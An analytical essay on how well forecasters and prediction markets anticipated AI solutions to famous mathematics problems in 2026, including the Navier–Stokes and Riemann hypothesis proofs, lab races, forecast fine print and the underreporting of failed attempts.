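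Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* asked for the number solved by 1 May 2026. The 118 forecasters gave about 63% to one or fewer, which was the outcome, 29% to two, and 8% to more than two. The forecast was good, but it would have been a poor guide to the next six months. A comment at the newsletter Understanding AI later counted three solutions out of 50, mostly to less interesting problems. Nobody could have predicted solutions to a third of the most famous open problems from that 6% score.

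Traders expected progress, but more slowly than it came. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* covered the open conjectures on a Wikipedia list. Traders put the chance that AI would solve at least one before 2027 at 18% in October 2025 and 29% by April 2026. The first in a wave of AI results came on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a moderately famous problem in geometry.

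In the item-threshold model, the famous problems behaved like a benchmark whose items have similar thresholds. The score stayed near zero while models improved greatly on other tests, then rose to about a third within six months. At least among the third that were solved, problems that look very different in difficulty to mathematicians seem to have been similarly difficult for AI.

Benchmarks would have been even less help in predicting which problems AI would solve. Binder's rates show no tendency for the most famous problems to stay unsolved longest. AI solved half of the top ten, which Binder thinks may be due to luck or extra effort. Luck is plausible, since if each problem had a 32% chance of being solved, AI would solve five or more of the ten about one time in five. The type of problem didn't matter much either. Counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared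 with a quarter of the human results over the past decade, although some mathematicians had suspected that language models were mainly good at finding them.

Knowing the techniques did not help with prediction either. Roman Sauer had developed an unusual method of replacing one kind of geometric object with another. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A forecaster working from benchmark scores had little chance of predicting where the method would work if the person who knew it best did not see it.

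### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium problem asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The official statement has four versions, labeled A to D. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, while proving C or D would show that they can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

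OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company proved C and D. It had started training a new model on 28 August, and the model was doing far better on internal tests than earlier models. On 1 September, researchers heard a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They assigned groups of AI agents to all the open Millennium problems, gave different groups different versions of each problem, and added some easier questions.

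One of the easier questions was about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents showed in about 50 hours that the equations can break down even with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The researchers also passed useful ideas between groups of agents. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. Writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours.

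By then, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on these equations for about a year. They used language models to extend an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had realized that the outside force, which most experts ignored, might be used to make the equations break down. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until 15 August, when Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Euler equations can break down with a smooth force. OpenAI acknowledges that they proved this first. In November they announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

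Google DeepMind was a third contender. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, predicted in January 2025 that a solution would come within a year to a year and a half, according to Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* His prediction was about two months too early, which is very close for a single event, but a bet on Google DeepMind based on it would have lost.

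### How much depended on one decision

OpenAI might easily have done something else in the first week of September. Without the rumor, it might have started later, and if the agents had failed on the Euler equations, it would have had less reason to focus on Navier–Stokes. A forecaster would have needed to predict several choices inside one company that depended on a model outsiders had not seen.

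OpenAI's executives told reporters that the effort had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Binder estimates that it cost $2.7 million and used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, compared with a mean cost of about $110 for nine other problems. Even so, it used less than 1% of the compute in a 10²⁶-FLOP training run. An attempt is a small expense for a lab that already has a capable enough model, so the date of the solution probably depended more on when such a model existed than on who approved the spending.

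The rival results support this. OpenAI's proof came on 5 September and Buckmaster and Alpöge's on 20 November. If OpenAI had never tried, and the others had worked at the same pace, the solution would have come about eleven weeks later. OpenAI's decision therefore affected the answer to a question with a deadline at the end of September, but not to one covering all of 2026.

Suppose that three groups would each finish at a random time within the same twelve months. On average, the first solution comes after three months. Its date has a standard deviation of 2.3 months, compared with 3.5 months for a single group. With two groups instead of three, the expected date is only a month later. A race therefore makes the date of the first solution more predictable, but the winner is still very hard to forecast.

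This argument assumes that the groups worked independently, and in September they did not. OpenAI started because of a rumor that it later traced to Buckmaster and Alpöge. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, though it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. After OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge had more reason to hurry, and they may have learned from its proof. The results therefore came close together partly because one group's progress caused another's. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned that a mere rumor can now set off "a massive amount of AI-powered effort". Solutions to famous problems may therefore come in clusters, and news of one serious attempt should raise a forecaster's probability that any group will find a solution.

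### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's internal Claude models on 20 November 2026, the same day as the stronger Navier–Stokes result. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

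According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search for the proof from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might be combined, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Very few people expected the Riemann proof so soon. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and prediction markets put the odds low. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, which was far above the historical rate. At a rate of 1% per problem per year, the chance of solving at least one of five problems would be only about 1.2%, assuming roughly three months were left. At the rate of 60% a year that Binder measured for most problems, it would be about 53%. But Binder's rate comes from a period that includes the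 Riemann proof and much of the autumn's work, so nobody could have calculated it when the forecast was made.

There had been one strong hint on 6 October, when OpenAI's release included a proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which Tim Santens called "complete science fiction" in Proofs and Prompts. That day, a forecaster could reasonably have raised the probability of a proof of the full hypothesis, but by how much was a matter of judgment, because mathematicians had no record of how long the full result usually takes after such a step.

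This problem also had a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with other mathematicians months before. Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced Masullo's proof a few hours after Alpöge's. The shared date is weak evidence that the timing did not depend on one lab's compute, since the first announcement could have prompted the second. But both proofs had been taking shape in the same year, after 167 years without one. If Masullo's draft, which mathematicians are still checking, holds up, it would be better evidence than the Navier–Stokes race, because the two efforts had much less in common.

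### Fine print in the forecasts

For Millennium problems, forecasters also have to predict an institution's decision. Before these results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel for the probability that AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help to solve one. The question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognized the solution, which requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

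In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, superforecaster Dan Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of the waiting period, then 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Both experts and superforecasters on the panel gave a median of about 20% for 2030. Mayland relied mostly on Hassabis's prediction and did not know whether mathematics benchmarks were a useful comparison.

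A proof from September 2026 can't meet the two-year condition before September 2028, so the 2% forecast will score almost perfectly even though the proof was finished more than a year before the deadline. That score would be a misleading measure of how well people predicted AI.

### Failures and hindsight

Published cases are mostly successes. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The comment at Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1 to 5% of the conjectures it tried, and said that the Millennium problems were among the failures. If every attempt cost $2,000, each solution would cost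 $40,000 at a 5% success rate and $200,000 at 1%, counting failed attempts.

The missing attempts also make dates harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether earlier models failed at a problem or were never seriously tried on it. If labs tried the Riemann hypothesis with every new model and failed each time until November, the date of the proof is roughly when models became good enough. If nobody had made a serious attempt before, an earlier model might have managed it.

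OpenAI disclosed more about the September run. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. They also tried every other open Millennium problem and solved none of them. But OpenAI moved agents away from those problems partway through, so the run did not fully test whether the model could solve them.

A fixed public list avoids some of this selection because every unsolved problem stays visible. Epoch AI's list is a small example. Left to Solve, a website with 57,410 open problems, also has a "Graveyard" of unsuccessful attempts and the reasons they failed. Forecasters could eventually use records like these to estimate a success rate per attempt, though volunteers' attempts may be a poor guide to what a lab could do with 10,000 agents and an unreleased model.

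Hindsight is harder to correct for. The Riemann story can now be told as a steady approach, from the unit distance conjecture in May through Navier–Stokes in September to the quasi-Riemann result in October. The superforecasters who gave 10% had access to the same facts, except any that emerged after they answered. OpenAI's partial results could support an equally smooth story about the Hodge conjecture, which is still open.
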